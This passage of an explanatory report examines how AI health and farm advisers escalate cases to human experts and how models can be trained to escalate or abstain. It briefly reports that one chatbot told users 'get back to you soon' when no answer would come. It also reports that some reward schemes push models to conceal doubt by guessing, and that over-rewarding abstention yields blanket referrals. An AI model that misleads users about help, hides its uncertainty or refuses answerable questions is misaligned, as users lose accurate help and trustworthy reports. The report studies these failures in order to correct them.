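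The unanswered farming questions therefore came to about 43,000, or 120 a day. The 2024 paper describes how Digital Green adds content to fill such gaps, which helps farmers who ask later, but it describes no handoff to an expert for the farmer whose question went unanswered. At 15 minutes a question, five or six full-time agronomists could have answered all 43,000, and a smaller team could have taken only those with the most at stake.

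The service's answers were also not always useful. An automated check rated 18% of responses as having low relevance to the question. In one case, a farmer asked about late blight in coffee and the answer described bacterial blight. If the service had escalated only the questions it left unanswered, no expert would have seen this one.

Digital Green employs experts, but mostly behind the scenes. In their 2026 paper on fine-tuning, Singh and colleagues describe four reviewers who correct answers in batches, prioritizing low-confidence answers and common questions. The corrections become training data. Singh and colleagues also say that responsible deployment requires flagging uncertain answers for escalation to experts, but they don't describe a live system that does this.

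Such a system may save the most work on common dose questions. In the review data, about 20% of question types make up 70% of the volume, and reviewers agreed with each other on more than 90% of doses and other quantities. One approved answer to a common dose question could therefore serve many farmers. Each answer would need an expiry date, because pesticide approvals and resistance can change within one to three years, and a region, because pests and permitted products in Bihar differ from those in western Kenya.

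The Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP) initiative, funded by the Gates Foundation, supported five AI advisers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. One is Farmer.Chat. The others came from partnerships led by the rice research institute IRRI, the Indian company DeHaat, the phone-service company Viamo and the charity Opportunity International.

Collis and colleagues describe a design common to all five. Software transcribes the question, translates it if necessary and fetches weather or soil data. A language model then writes an answer from approved documents, and the software translates it back and reads it aloud. No step in this design passes a case to a person. Some partners work closely with extension agents and may have local arrangements for doing so, but a farmer can't rely on one. The paper also lists asking users for missing information among the improvements that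 language models still need.

Some of the errors it describes would be hard for the software to detect. In one, speech recognition turned the Hindi pronunciation of "mushroom" into a word for mosquitoes. In another, translation software interpreted a spelling of the word for paddy rice as "money". The language model then received a clear question about the wrong thing, so its confidence could have been high. Repeating the key fact back to the user would catch many such errors, as it would with voice messages to a health service.

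TelecomTalk's *PM-KISAN Scheme Disburses Rs 4.27 Lakh Crore; AI Chatbot Boosts Farmer Outreach* reports that the chatbot for India's national farm income payment has handled 9.5 million queries from 5.3 million farmers. Indian Cooperative's *'Bharati AI' Offers One-Call Farm Advice* (2026) describes a newer government voice assistant for farming problems. Neither article explains what happens to a question the assistant can't settle. The government could send such cases to the call centres or to Kisan Sarathi's scientists, so anyone evaluating these assistants should ask whether they pass on the details of a case or the farmer has to call again.

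Farmers may need a referral even for payment problems, as a case from a small human-run helpline shows. The Centre for Sustainable Agriculture's *2,393 Farmers 4 Districts 3 Years One Number to Call* describes a woman in Andhra Pradesh whose payment was five months late. Two local offices had failed to help. A field coordinator found that her land record was out of date on the government portal, phoned the agriculture officer and had it corrected. Three weeks later she received 5,500 rupees. Correct information about the payment rules from a chatbot would not have solved her problem, because someone had to take responsibility for changing the record.

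### What KrishokTech does differently

KrishokTech, the Bengali system from October 2026 that deleted the tenfold dose, makes most of these decisions outside the language model. It works in this order:

1. **Refer.** Before it searches for anything, the software converts slang and Latin-script spellings to standard terms and looks for high-risk chemicals, poisoning and self-harm. A match ends the process, so the model never drafts an answer. The farmer gets a phone number instead.
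2. **Ask.** When the software asks which crop a treatment question concerns, it also offers a card of non-chemical advice and the option of a referral.
3. **Confirm.** If the text mentions potato and the photograph shows rice, the software withholds chemical advice until the farmer chooses one.
4. **Drop.** After the model drafts an answer, the software deletes any sentence with a dose that the official guidance doesn't support.

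The first step depends heavily on handling informal spelling. Reza and colleagues wrote 85 high-risk requests in slang, Latin letters or indirect language, such as "parakwat" for paraquat. A check that covered only formal spellings caught one of them. The full version caught all 85 and wrongly stopped none of 15 harmless questions. With only 15 harmless questions, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 18%.

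The best-known result concerns answers based on the wrong crop. An ordinary search returned at least one passage about another crop instead of the farmer's own for 146 of 400 difficult questions (36.5%). Specifying the crop in the search reduced this to 121 questions, and filtering out passages that named only other crops reduced it to zero.

That zero may understate the errors, because the filter and the test used the same list of crop names. When the researchers read the titles in 30 of the filtered results, four included a crop missing from the list, such as carrot or sweet potato. The test also assumed that the system already knew the right crop. The filter is clearly useful, but a service that adopts it should expect some errors.

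The last two checks did well in artificial tests. The software detected 453 of 454 conflicts between text and photograph, and removed 114 of 118 wrong doses that the researchers had inserted into good answers. The dose check covers only doses, so a correct dose of the wrong product could still get through if the guidance lists that product for the same crop.

KrishokTech's weak point is that it refers farmers without handing off their cases, so the software has no record of whether anyone answered. It also sends farmers with chemical questions to the call centre in the centre's busiest months. If KrishokTech had a million users and one in ten followed such a referral each year, the centre's calls would more than double. Reza and colleagues have not measured the effect on extension staff. A better version would send the call centre the question, the name of the crop, the photograph and the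 reason for the referral, and would limit referrals to a number the centre had agreed to take.

### Does adding a person improve the harvest?

Nobody appears to have published a trial comparing AI farm advice alone with the same advice plus a human expert. In one article, the World Bank states that combining the two increases impact and cuts the cost of extension from about $5 per farmer per year to under $1. It names no study, and in the same article it gives the current cost of delivering these services as about $1.50. It also reports profits up to 4.7 times higher with one AI adviser but mentions no comparison group, and the farmers who choose such a service and stay with it may well have done better anyway.

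Gakhar, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging agronomic science and context specific farm-level advisory through generative AI*, reviewed 190 sources on AI for farming, with a focus on Indian rice. They say one of the field's most important gaps is between what the technology can do and what has been proven to benefit farmers. They also conclude that these systems need human oversight. Oversight is a sensible precaution, but their conclusion isn't evidence that it raises yields.

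The closest trial predates today's chatbots. In *'Mobile'izing Agricultural Advice*, Cole and Fernando (2021) studied a phone service in Gujarat on which cotton farmers recorded questions and agronomists replied later. Over two years, farmers changed where they got their information and adopted inputs that the service recommended, but they found no systematic gains in yields or profits. Better decisions are therefore not proof of better harvests, although weather and prices vary so much that a real gain can be hard to detect.

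Farmers like the AI services. In a survey of more than 800 users of the AIEP services, the average net promoter score (the share of enthusiasts minus the share of critics) was about 60, compared with an average of 46 for comparable services worldwide. But among farmers who had not followed the advice, half said they couldn't get or afford what it required. A distant specialist would not have helped them much, but a local extension worker might have known which shop had the product or what they could use instead. The best person to receive a farming case may therefore be someone who knows the village, even if a specialist knows more about the disease.

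A good trial would have to assign whole villages to one version or the other, because farmers share advice, and the versions would be harder to compare if neighbors used different ones. It would also need to run for more than one season.

### Telemedicine, helplines and extension compared

The times in this table come from the services described in this section and the previous two. Some services achieve these times, but they may be much better than what a new service should promise.

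| | Telemedicine | Helplines | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Urgency** | Minutes to weeks, depending on the symptoms | Often minutes, and the contact may end at any time | Usually days within a season, but poisoning needs emergency care at once |
| **Who receives the case** | A doctor, nurse practitioner or specialist | A nurse or counsellor, or an ambulance crew | A phone adviser or extension worker, then a specialist or laboratory |
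| **Response time** | 15 minutes for a doctor's check at Alan, and a median of one day for a specialist's written reply in Ontario | About 30 seconds on average for answered 988 calls, and up to nine minutes on average for texts in the slowest months | 2.4 minutes on average to reach a phone adviser in India, up to 72 hours promised at Hyderabad's third level, and longer for a visit |
| **Must the expert see the problem in person?** | Sometimes, for an examination or test | Usually not, but the caller may have to go to hospital | Often, through a field visit or a sample, though a photograph may be enough |
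| **Who answers for the result** | The licensed clinician who approves the advice | The nurse or counsellor, until another service accepts the case | Often nobody by name, and the farmer bears the loss |
| **How the service learns the outcome** | Medical records and follow-up appointments | Follow-up calls or linked hospital records, but seldom for anonymous callers | A call or visit after treatment and again at harvest, which few services make |

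## Decide what the assistant does while no expert is available

A service can escalate the right cases, prepare them well and still get no reply. This happened to ASHABot, the chatbot for India's community health workers (ASHAs). Ramjee and colleagues ran it for 107 days in 2024 with 20 ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives in Salumbar, a rural district of Rajasthan. The chatbot answered about five in six clinical questions from its documents and forwarded the rest.

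| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Clinical questions forwarded to the nurse-midwives | 264 |
| Prompts asking a nurse-midwife to take a question | 6,915 |
| Prompts the nurse-midwives accepted | 1,491 |
| Messages they sent in reply | 788 |
| Questions that got an answer three of them agreed on | 19 |

The 19 agreed answers took 58.6 hours on average. By then the ASHAs had usually found an answer elsewhere, and they often overlooked the reply. The other 245 questions, or 93%, never got an agreed answer.

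### Why so few answers came back

The 264 questions came to only about 17 a week, so even with three replies to each, a nurse-midwife had to write just three or four a week. But the system sent each nurse-midwife about 30 prompts a week, and they ignored nearly four in five. Most saw no incentive to take part, financial or otherwise, and some found the questions too basic. It is also easy to leave a prompt for someone else when everyone receives it.

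Even when experts accepted a prompt, they often didn't answer the question. They sent about one message for every two questions they opened. Some questions were unclear, such as one about a dose that didn't say whether the patient was a mother or a newborn, and the system gave experts no way to ask for clarification. In one question, software transcribed the tuberculosis vaccine BCG as "BCC", and a nurse-midwife ignored the question because she thought "BCC" was a vaccine she didn't know. The original recording came with the transcript, but many experts didn't want to play it in public.

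Fear of blame also kept questions from being answered. One nurse-midwife worried that others would judge her if she admitted not knowing something simple, and most nurse-midwives ignored such questions instead of saying "I don't know". She also didn't answer a question about how long a pregnant woman can safely walk, because the answer depends on the pregnancy and a mistake could do harm. That was sensible, but the ASHA got no reply or explanation. A button marked "needs a doctor" would have let the nurse-midwife pass the question on without looking ignorant.

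Requiring three replies then wasted much of the nurse-midwives' work. The average question got 2.28 replies. If each agreed answer used three or four replies, more than 700 of the 788 messages never helped an ASHA. For questions where a mistake would do little harm, the system could have sent the first relevant reply, labelled as one nurse-midwife's opinion, and kept the majority vote for questions about matters such as doses.

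Nobody replied after 5 pm, so a question sent at 5:30 had to wait until at least the next morning. The chatbot still told ASHAs it would check with the nurse-midwives and "get back to you soon", according to a presentation by Ramjee and colleagues.

### Set a deadline and name an owner

The later design, which Jain describes in *DILBot*, asks more people and has a time limit. The system first asks ten nurse-midwives, then ten more after an hour and another ten after two hours. It stops as soon as it has three relevant replies, or after four hours.

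A larger pool helps a lot unless people hardly ever reply. Suppose each person has a one-in-ten chance of sending a usable reply before the deadline, independently of the others. With 15 people, 18% of questions get at least three replies, and with 30 people, 59% do. If the chance is one in 20, only 19% of questions get at least three replies, even with 30 people.

The deadline also has to fit the working day. If a question with a four-hour limit is sent at 4 pm, an expert is likely to be available for only the first hour. The service could hold routine questions until the next morning and count the four hours from then. For urgent ones, the assistant should give interim advice immediately instead of waiting for the deadline to pass.

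Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India’s frontline health workers* says answers come back "within hours", much faster than the average in the trial. The service has since grown to more than 11,000 ASHAs and 50,000 questions in five districts, according to Ho and Jain's *Lessons from deploying HealthBots with experts-in-the-loop*, which doesn't report how many forwarded questions now get an answer in time.

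CataractBot, an earlier chatbot built on the same software, had far fewer unanswered questions. It serves patients at an Indian eye hospital and sends each medical question to the doctor who will operate on that patient. If this doctor doesn't respond within three hours, a second doctor gets the question too, and both get a reminder after six hours. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) followed 318 patients and relatives for 24 weeks. Checks took 2 hours and 40 minutes on average, and the doctors ignored about 1% of medical questions.

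The comparison is uneven because the hospital doctors were looking after their own surgical patients and could approve a draft with one tap, while ASHABot's nurse-midwives had to write each answer from scratch. Even so, hospital staff ignored 25% of questions about logistics, such as the time of an operation. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that answering these was unrewarding because an answer for one patient can't be reused for the next. A service with nurse-midwives could assign each question to one of them by name, with a second as backup, and attach the closest passage from the documents as a starting point. It could also limit daily requests to each expert and let users rephrase an unclear question before the system forwards it, as Ramjee and colleagues advise.

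### The fallback order

Some questions will still get no answer in time. The assistant can then go through seven options in order and combine all those whose conditions are met.

1. **Give the part of the answer that is safe.** This part must be correct however the open question turns out, and it must not mislead on its own. CataractBot goes further by sending its whole draft within seconds, marked as unverified. Doctors later corrected about 15% of the medical drafts. The risk is acceptable if the correction will arrive before the patient acts, as with a question about washing hair next week. With ASHABot's delays, it usually would not.
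2. **Recommend a reversible action.** The user should be able to undo it, or lose very little if it was unnecessary. Waiting counts as an action, and it isn't always reversible. Delaying an iron supplement by a day is harmless, but delaying an epilepsy medicine can cause a seizure.
3. **Name the warning signs and a time to seek care.** This applies whenever the problem could get worse. The user must be able to see the signs without equipment, and the time should match when a clinic or office is open.
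4. **State the real waiting time.** The service should take it from its own records. An honest message from ASHABot during the trial would have said that about one forwarded question in 14 got an agreed answer, typically after a day or more. If the deadline passes, the assistant should tell the user that no answer is coming.
5. **Ask another human.** That person should be reachable in time, more likely than the user to be right, and someone the user is willing to tell. One ASHA avoided asking the chatbot about domestic violence because she feared that the question could be traced back to her. She would hardly want software to pass it to a neighbour.
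6. **Save the question for the next visit.** This works if the answer will be just as useful in a week.
7. **Withhold advice.** This is right if a mistake could do serious, permanent harm and the assistant is no more likely to be right than the user alone. The assistant should say what it is withholding and why, and still give the warning signs.

The sixth option may be better than it looks. ASHAs in Salumbar usually meet their nurse-midwife once a week, and nurse-midwives preferred to answer in person because they could ask for details. Some ASHAs forget what they meant to ask, so the assistant could keep a list of questions for the meeting. Seventeen questions a week shared among 15 nurse-midwives is just over one each. The list should leave out names, since some ASHAs had been scolded for not knowing basic facts. A spoken answer can also reach more people. One ASHA played a chatbot reply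 aloud to 16 or 17 colleagues.

When ASHABot failed, the ASHAs made similar choices themselves. They took critical questions to handbooks, nurse-midwives or doctors. One asked the chatbot three times for a list of hospitals that offered free treatment under a government scheme, then sent her patients to the two she already knew. They usually dropped questions they had asked out of curiosity.

### Two cases worked through

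The first case comes from the same trial. An ASHA asked about accidentally giving infants too much iron syrup, which is hard to measure when a baby is waving its hands. The chatbot had no answer. Suppose she asks at 6 pm and the baby seems well. In the second, the farmer with blight writes at 6 pm on a Monday and has to spray by Friday. The agronomist's first free hour is on Thursday morning.

| Option | Iron syrup | Potato blight |
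|---|---|---|
| Safe part | Keep breastfeeding | It is probably blight; remove the infected leaves |
| Reversible action | Give no more iron until someone has advised you | Do not mix anything tonight; photograph the label of any product you have |
| Warning signs and time | Go to hospital now if the baby had more than a few extra drops, or if you don't know how much. Also go if the baby vomits, has diarrhoea or becomes unusually sleepy | Phone the farm call centre on Wednesday morning if the spots have reached the stems |
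| Waiting time | Nurse-midwives reply from early morning | The agronomist should reply by noon on Thursday |
| Another human | Phone the health officer at the clinic tonight | Ask the extension worker in the next block |
| Next visit | How to measure drops for a restless baby | Which resistant varieties to plant next season |
| Withhold | Any statement that the extra dose was harmless | The product and the dose |

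The table shows the order for deciding, but the message starts with the hospital instruction, as in any danger-sign template. The amount of syrup matters most because a large overdose of iron can kill a small child, and a poisoned child may seem to recover before getting worse. A service's clinicians would have to set the limit and approve the wording. In the real case, the ASHA asked a community health officer, who told her an extra drop or two would do no harm.

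The blight case is harder because the farmer may miss the last day for spraying while waiting for an answer. If no reply has come by noon on Thursday, the assistant should say so immediately and direct the farmer to the call centre. If the farmer already has an approved product for potato blight, the dose on its label is more reliable than the one in the assistant's draft. The assistant can check that the label names the crop and the disease, then read it aloud from the photograph.

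### Support the person who is already there

When no expert is free, a nurse, clinical officer or ASHA may still be with the patient. Helping that person do the job better can make some escalations unnecessary. This takes no expert time per case, and the person can examine the patient, which a remote doctor can't.

The largest tests come from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda's AI Consult reads the electronic record while the officer fills it in, and the officer makes every decision. AI Consult shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a comment the officer can ignore, and red for a possible danger the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

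*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult over 39,849 visits. Independent doctors rated the notes from a sample of these visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda and OpenAI, whose model the tool used, ran the study together.

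*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested in a randomised trial whether patients did better with the tool. In 2025, 103 clinical officers saw 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officer did not, but the two groups of officers worked in different mixes of clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore found no significant difference, and any real benefit is probably small.

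Both results can be true, because most patients in primary care get better within two weeks even after an imperfect visit. Preventing errors therefore changes few short-term outcomes. The 2025 figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool, yet treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial. Experts in the trial also judged the diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with the tool. Agweyu and colleagues note that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays. The clinics already had regular audits and feedback, so a weaker health system might benefit more, but nobody has shown this yet.

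The officers also usually didn't follow the advice in full. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases and partly in 57%. The experts thought the officer's response was justified in only 28%. Patients might therefore benefit more if officers followed more of the advice, as long as they still rejected the few bad alerts. At four cents a patient, the tool is worth using even for a small benefit.

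Two of Penda's design lessons apply to other services. In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The current version runs automatically. Timing mattered just as much. Penda considered checking the record when the patient left for the pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the treatment and found it awkward to take back. The tool now checks each part of the record as soon as the clinician moves on from it. After Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool, the reduction in treatment errors rose from 4% in the first weeks, which could be due to chance, to 13%.

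ASHAs need this kind of support even more but are harder to reach with it. For *We Are Tired of Explaining* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026), an actor phoned 20 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan, posing as a woman asking about family planning. The ASHAs' estimates of recovery time after sterilisation ranged from eight days to two months, and none of them said the estimate was uncertain. One told the caller that a contraceptive injection would not affect her periods, although it often does. An assistant with approved documents could correct both problems in seconds, without an expert.

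However, 19 of the 20 had heard of ASHABot but none had used it in the past month. They described heavy workloads, and one said she couldn't afford the mobile data. A separate chatbot is one more task for someone who already spends hours on digital forms. It would be better to build the advice into those forms, as Penda did with its records. For example, if an ASHA enters a low weight for a newborn, the form could immediately show how often to feed the baby and which signs mean it should go to a clinic.

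An ASHA has only a few weeks of training, so she is less able than a clinical officer to notice a bad suggestion. Ramjee and colleagues found that ASHAs gradually stopped checking the chatbot's answers and were inclined to believe it over their nurse-midwife. But the most active user rejected a correct answer about when to take iron tablets because her nurse-midwife shared her mistaken belief. For workers with little training, the assistant should mostly suggest things to observe and simple steps from the official manual, and leave diagnosis to others.

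### Should the assistant say more where no expert can be reached?

If no expert will reply in time, the assistant's answer no longer competes with an expert's. It competes with whatever the user would do alone. Let p be the assistant's chance of being right, as before, and b the user's chance of doing the right thing without it. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, answering is better whenever

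p > b

An answer that is 70% likely to be right is far below a 95% threshold, but it still helps someone who would otherwise be right only half the time. A service that withholds it for safety leaves that person worse off. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* argues that the human right to health might require access to medical AI where evidence shows that it improves a population's health, and notes that existing care also has problems with accuracy and bias.

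The weak point of this argument is the claim that the user has no alternative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people ask the same question and the assistant's answer would be right for 70 of them. If everyone follows the answer, 70 people get the right treatment. If the assistant declines to answer, 30 people travel to a clinic, which treats 95% of them correctly, and 40% of those who stay at home do the right thing, so about 57 people get the right treatment. But if 60 people would have travelled, 73 would get the right treatment without the answer, so giving it does harm. The break-even point is about 55 travellers. A service should therefore find out what its users do when the assistant declines to answer, for example by phoning a sample of them a week later.

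The alternative may also be poor care rather than no care. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that, in poorer countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions are among people who had already reached the health system. Better support for the staff who see such patients might save more of them than bolder advice to people at home.

Critics also doubt that p is high enough where b is low. According to *AI conversational agents as population health infrastructure*, chatbots developed mainly in rich, English-speaking settings may be less reliable for the people with the greatest unmet need. A score on an English medical exam is therefore weak evidence of how well a chatbot would handle a voice message in Mewari, which most of Salumbar's ASHAs speak. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* accepts that the access argument has force, but argues that access to an unvalidated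 tool isn't the same as access to appropriate care. It would allow some low-risk support and require stronger evidence for diagnosis, treatment and crisis work.

The fairness objection goes further. If a city patient gets a doctor and a village patient gets a chatbot that is right 70% of the time, poorer people get a lower standard of care. The arrangement may become permanent, because a health department can more comfortably leave a post vacant if a chatbot covers it. *Building health systems capable of leveraging AI* criticises plans that start from the technology and overlook the material conditions that care depends on. An assistant can recognise a probable infection in a newborn but can't give the injection. *Is Digital Healthcare Better Than None?* adds that low-income countries often have limited capacity to regulate such tools, so a bad one may stay in use longer.

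Medicine has also had to decide what to do when patients can't get expert care. The standard treatment for a baby under two months old with a serious bacterial infection is a week or more of injections in hospital, but many families can't get there or afford it. WHO's *Managing Possible Serious Bacterial Infection in Young Infants* (2015) sets out what a trained health worker should do if the family cannot or will not go. The preferred option is seven days of injections and oral antibiotics outside hospital. A simpler option has only two days of injections, with a compulsory check on the fourth day. Babies with signs of critical illness must still go to hospital.

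WHO (2024) has since extended the advice to the sickest babies when referral is impossible, recommending at least ten days of injected antibiotics, according to Guideline Central's *Management of Serious Bacterial Infections in Infants Aged 0–59 Days* (2024). Hospital is still the first choice for these babies.

WHO's approach answers much of the fairness objection. Its experts reviewed studies of the simpler treatments before recommending them, and its guideline specifies exactly when to use them and requires close follow-up. WHO also concluded that treatment outside hospital is good enough for all babies at least a week old whose only sign of illness is fast breathing. A lower level of care can therefore be sufficient, but only testing can show when.

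An AI service could follow the same approach by telling every user the best option first, then what to do if that is impossible. For example, it could say, "Take the baby to hospital now. If you cannot, call this health worker, who can start treatment today." The assistant then doesn't have to guess who is poor or remote, and users don't have to say they can't reach a doctor before they get the fallback advice. Some people who could have travelled will choose the easier option, so the fallback should include only advice that the service has tested against what people do without that advice.

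The service should also publish how often users in each district had to rely on the second option. The figures would show the health department where the missing staff are needed most, and make it harder to treat the chatbot as a replacement for them.

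## Train a model to escalate at the right time

A language model that can either answer a case or pass it on has an escalation threshold, even if nobody trained it to have one. The service using the model should measure that threshold before trying to change it.

### Measure the threshold a model already has

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds of eight models in *Act or Escalate?*, the April 2026 paper that also proves the cost rule. They used records of what real people did: whether a hotel guest kept or cancelled a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. Each test was a conversation with two turns:

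1. The model reads the case and a "signal", a sentence that says how often a simple rule is right on such cases. One signal says that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model explains its reasoning in a sentence and makes a prediction.
2. The model sees its own prediction and chooses either to act on it or to escalate to a human.

The signal gives every model the same information about accuracy, so differences in how often models escalate mostly reflect their thresholds. The researchers drew a straight line through each model's escalation rates at different accuracies and took the accuracy where the line crosses 50% as the model's implicit threshold. Under the cost rule, each threshold also implies how many expert reviews a wrong answer is worth.

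| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12 or 13 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | No cost could justify it |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No cost could justify it |

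A threshold over 100% means the line stays above 50% even for a prediction that is certain to be right. Model size did not predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini escalated far less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

In the 200-question example, where the right threshold is 95%, a model with a threshold of 56% would answer everything, at a cost of 388. A model with a threshold of 92% would happen to make the best choices, at a cost of 128, and one with a threshold over 100% would escalate everything, at a cost of 200. Real models don't switch this sharply between escalating and answering, and several of the measured curves were bumpy. All eight models have newer successors, so the spread of thresholds matters more than any single figure. If a supplier changes the model behind a service, the threshold could move by 40 points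 even if the instructions stay the same.

The researchers then removed the signal and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate. Models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and case type. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But its estimate was 38 points too low on one type of loan application and 27 points too high on one type of Wikipedia comment. A service that checked only the average would miss both errors. A model's confidence also didn't predict its caution. Mixtral 8x7B estimated its accuracy at 97% but had one of the two highest thresholds.

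### State the costs and allow reasoning

The easiest way to move a threshold is to change the instructions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which makes the right threshold 75%. They also let the models reason longer before deciding. The table shows the share of decisions that followed that threshold.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
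|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen's decisions improved only with both changes. With reasoning alone, Qwen made more accurate predictions but escalated less, so its decisions were no better. GPT-5-mini improved with either change, perhaps because its reasoning can't be switched off completely. The reasoning tests used only 50 cases per condition, so differences of a few points mean little.

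Any service can try this in an afternoon, and should. But in the best result, about one decision in eight was still wrong, even though these models were given the accuracy and the costs.

### Fine-tune on worked examples

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of the desired behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on answers that all follow the same steps:

1. Read the accuracy from the signal, such as 90%.
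2. Subtract it from 100% to get the error rate, here 10%.
3. Multiply the error rate by the cost of a wrong answer, measured in reviews. At 20 reviews, the expected cost is 2.
4. Escalate if the result is more than 1, the cost of one review. Otherwise act.

The training examples covered hotels, loans and Wikipedia comments, with costs from 2 to 50 reviews, worded in several ways. After training, the model made the right decision every time, except in one case where the two costs were equal. It also scored 100% on the film ratings, which were not in its training, so it had learned a procedure it could apply to a new subject.

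However, a line of ordinary code can carry out the same procedure without any training. The hard part is knowing the accuracy, which the signal supplied. Without it, the share of right decisions fell to about 84%. The model still followed the steps but made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%.

Even 84% makes the model look better than it is. The accuracy threshold is 50% if a wrong answer is as bad as 2 reviews, and at least 87.5% if it is as bad as 8 or more. In each case, a model that invents an accuracy of 80% makes the same decision every time, and that decision is usually right. The real accuracy matters most when a wrong answer is as bad as 4 reviews, where the threshold is 75%. There, only 48 to 68% of decisions were right, compared with about half for a coin toss.

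A service still has to estimate the model's accuracy from checked answers of the same type, adjusting for any bias in which answers get checked. Fine-tuning is most useful when the model must infer from the conversation how much harm a wrong answer would do, for example when a farmer mentions that this is the family's only field.

Deciding when to escalate is also harder for open-ended advice than in these tests. Each prediction had two possible values, so it was either right or wrong, and a guess would often be right. An answer about blight can name the right disease but recommend the wrong product and a dose meant for another crop. The chance of being right then has to be estimated for each part, and errors in some parts would do more harm than in others. The model also had only two actions, whereas an assistant can ask a question, or answer in part and escalate the rest. There is also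 no existing accuracy figure for a question that no user has asked before.

### Reward "I don't know" by the right amount

Another approach is to train a model to abstain, which means saying that it doesn't know. A service can then escalate whenever the model abstains. Researchers mostly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, software scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

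Whether a model learns to escalate depends on how its answers are scored in training. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. A guess then never scores worse than "I don't know", so the model learns to guess. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that this scoring quickly drives abstention to nearly zero. The model may be as uncertain as before, but its answers no longer show it. Because of this concealed doubt, the user can't tell a guess from a reliable answer.

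*TruthRL* instead gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns an average of p − (1 − p), which is above 0 only if p is more than 50%. This scoring is therefore right for a service in which a wrong answer costs two reviews. With a penalty of w points for a wrong answer, the threshold becomes

w/(1 + w)

Training a model to answer only when it is at least 95% confident requires a penalty of 19 points for a wrong answer. A service that uses the standard scores trains its model to answer questions about pesticide doses at a confidence level suited to lower-stakes questions, such as row spacing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which changing the score for "I don't know" directly controlled the balance between accuracy and false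 answers.

It is just as easy to reward abstention too much. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives 1 point for either a right answer or an open statement of uncertainty. With that reward alone, the safest policy would be never to answer. The training therefore also penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. With a moderate penalty, the model kept its accuracy and abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong. If a service's graders accept "please see a doctor" as a good reply to anything, they create the same incentive without the penalty, and the assistant will probably refer people whether or not it could have helped them.

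Training can also produce this result by accident. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied how this happens under a training method that compares several attempts at each question. Early in training, the attempts at many questions are all wrong answers or abstentions, so abstaining is the best option among them. The model learns to abstain in general before it has learned to answer. In the worst runs it abstained on everything, which left no differences between attempts to learn from.

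Their solution is to reward abstention only when none of the model's attempts is right. If at least one is right, abstaining loses as many points as a wrong answer. They also use the first stage of training mainly to teach the model to answer correctly. The table shows the results for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on biomedical questions it was not trained on. The last two columns add the loss per 100 questions, measured in expert reviews, assuming that experts are always right.

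| Training | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Cost if an error costs 2 | Cost if an error costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 55.8% | 0.3% | 43.9% | 88 | 878 |
| Points for right answers only | 66.0% | 0% | 34.0% | 68 | 680 |
| Fixed three-way scores | 39.0% | 57.0% | 4.0% | 65 | 137 |
| KARL | 57.7% | 32.8% | 9.5% | 52 | 223 |

Gao and colleagues prefer KARL because it reduces errors without losing right answers, which is sensible for a general chatbot. But the over-cautious model is better once a wrong answer is more than about 4.4 times as bad as an expert review. This is because KARL penalises a model for abstaining on a dose question that it gets right once in several attempts, even though most of its answers would be wrong.

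*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the score for abstaining according to how much the model's attempts agree. This method had the best results in five of six test categories, but it beat fixed three-way scores on only 17 of 31 datasets.

Neither KARL nor fixed scores would suit a service that gets 200 questions a day and can review only 20. At the rates in the table, the models would abstain on about 66 or 114 of the questions. The service would still need a way to rank these, because an abstention doesn't show how much a question matters.

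### Put a price on asking

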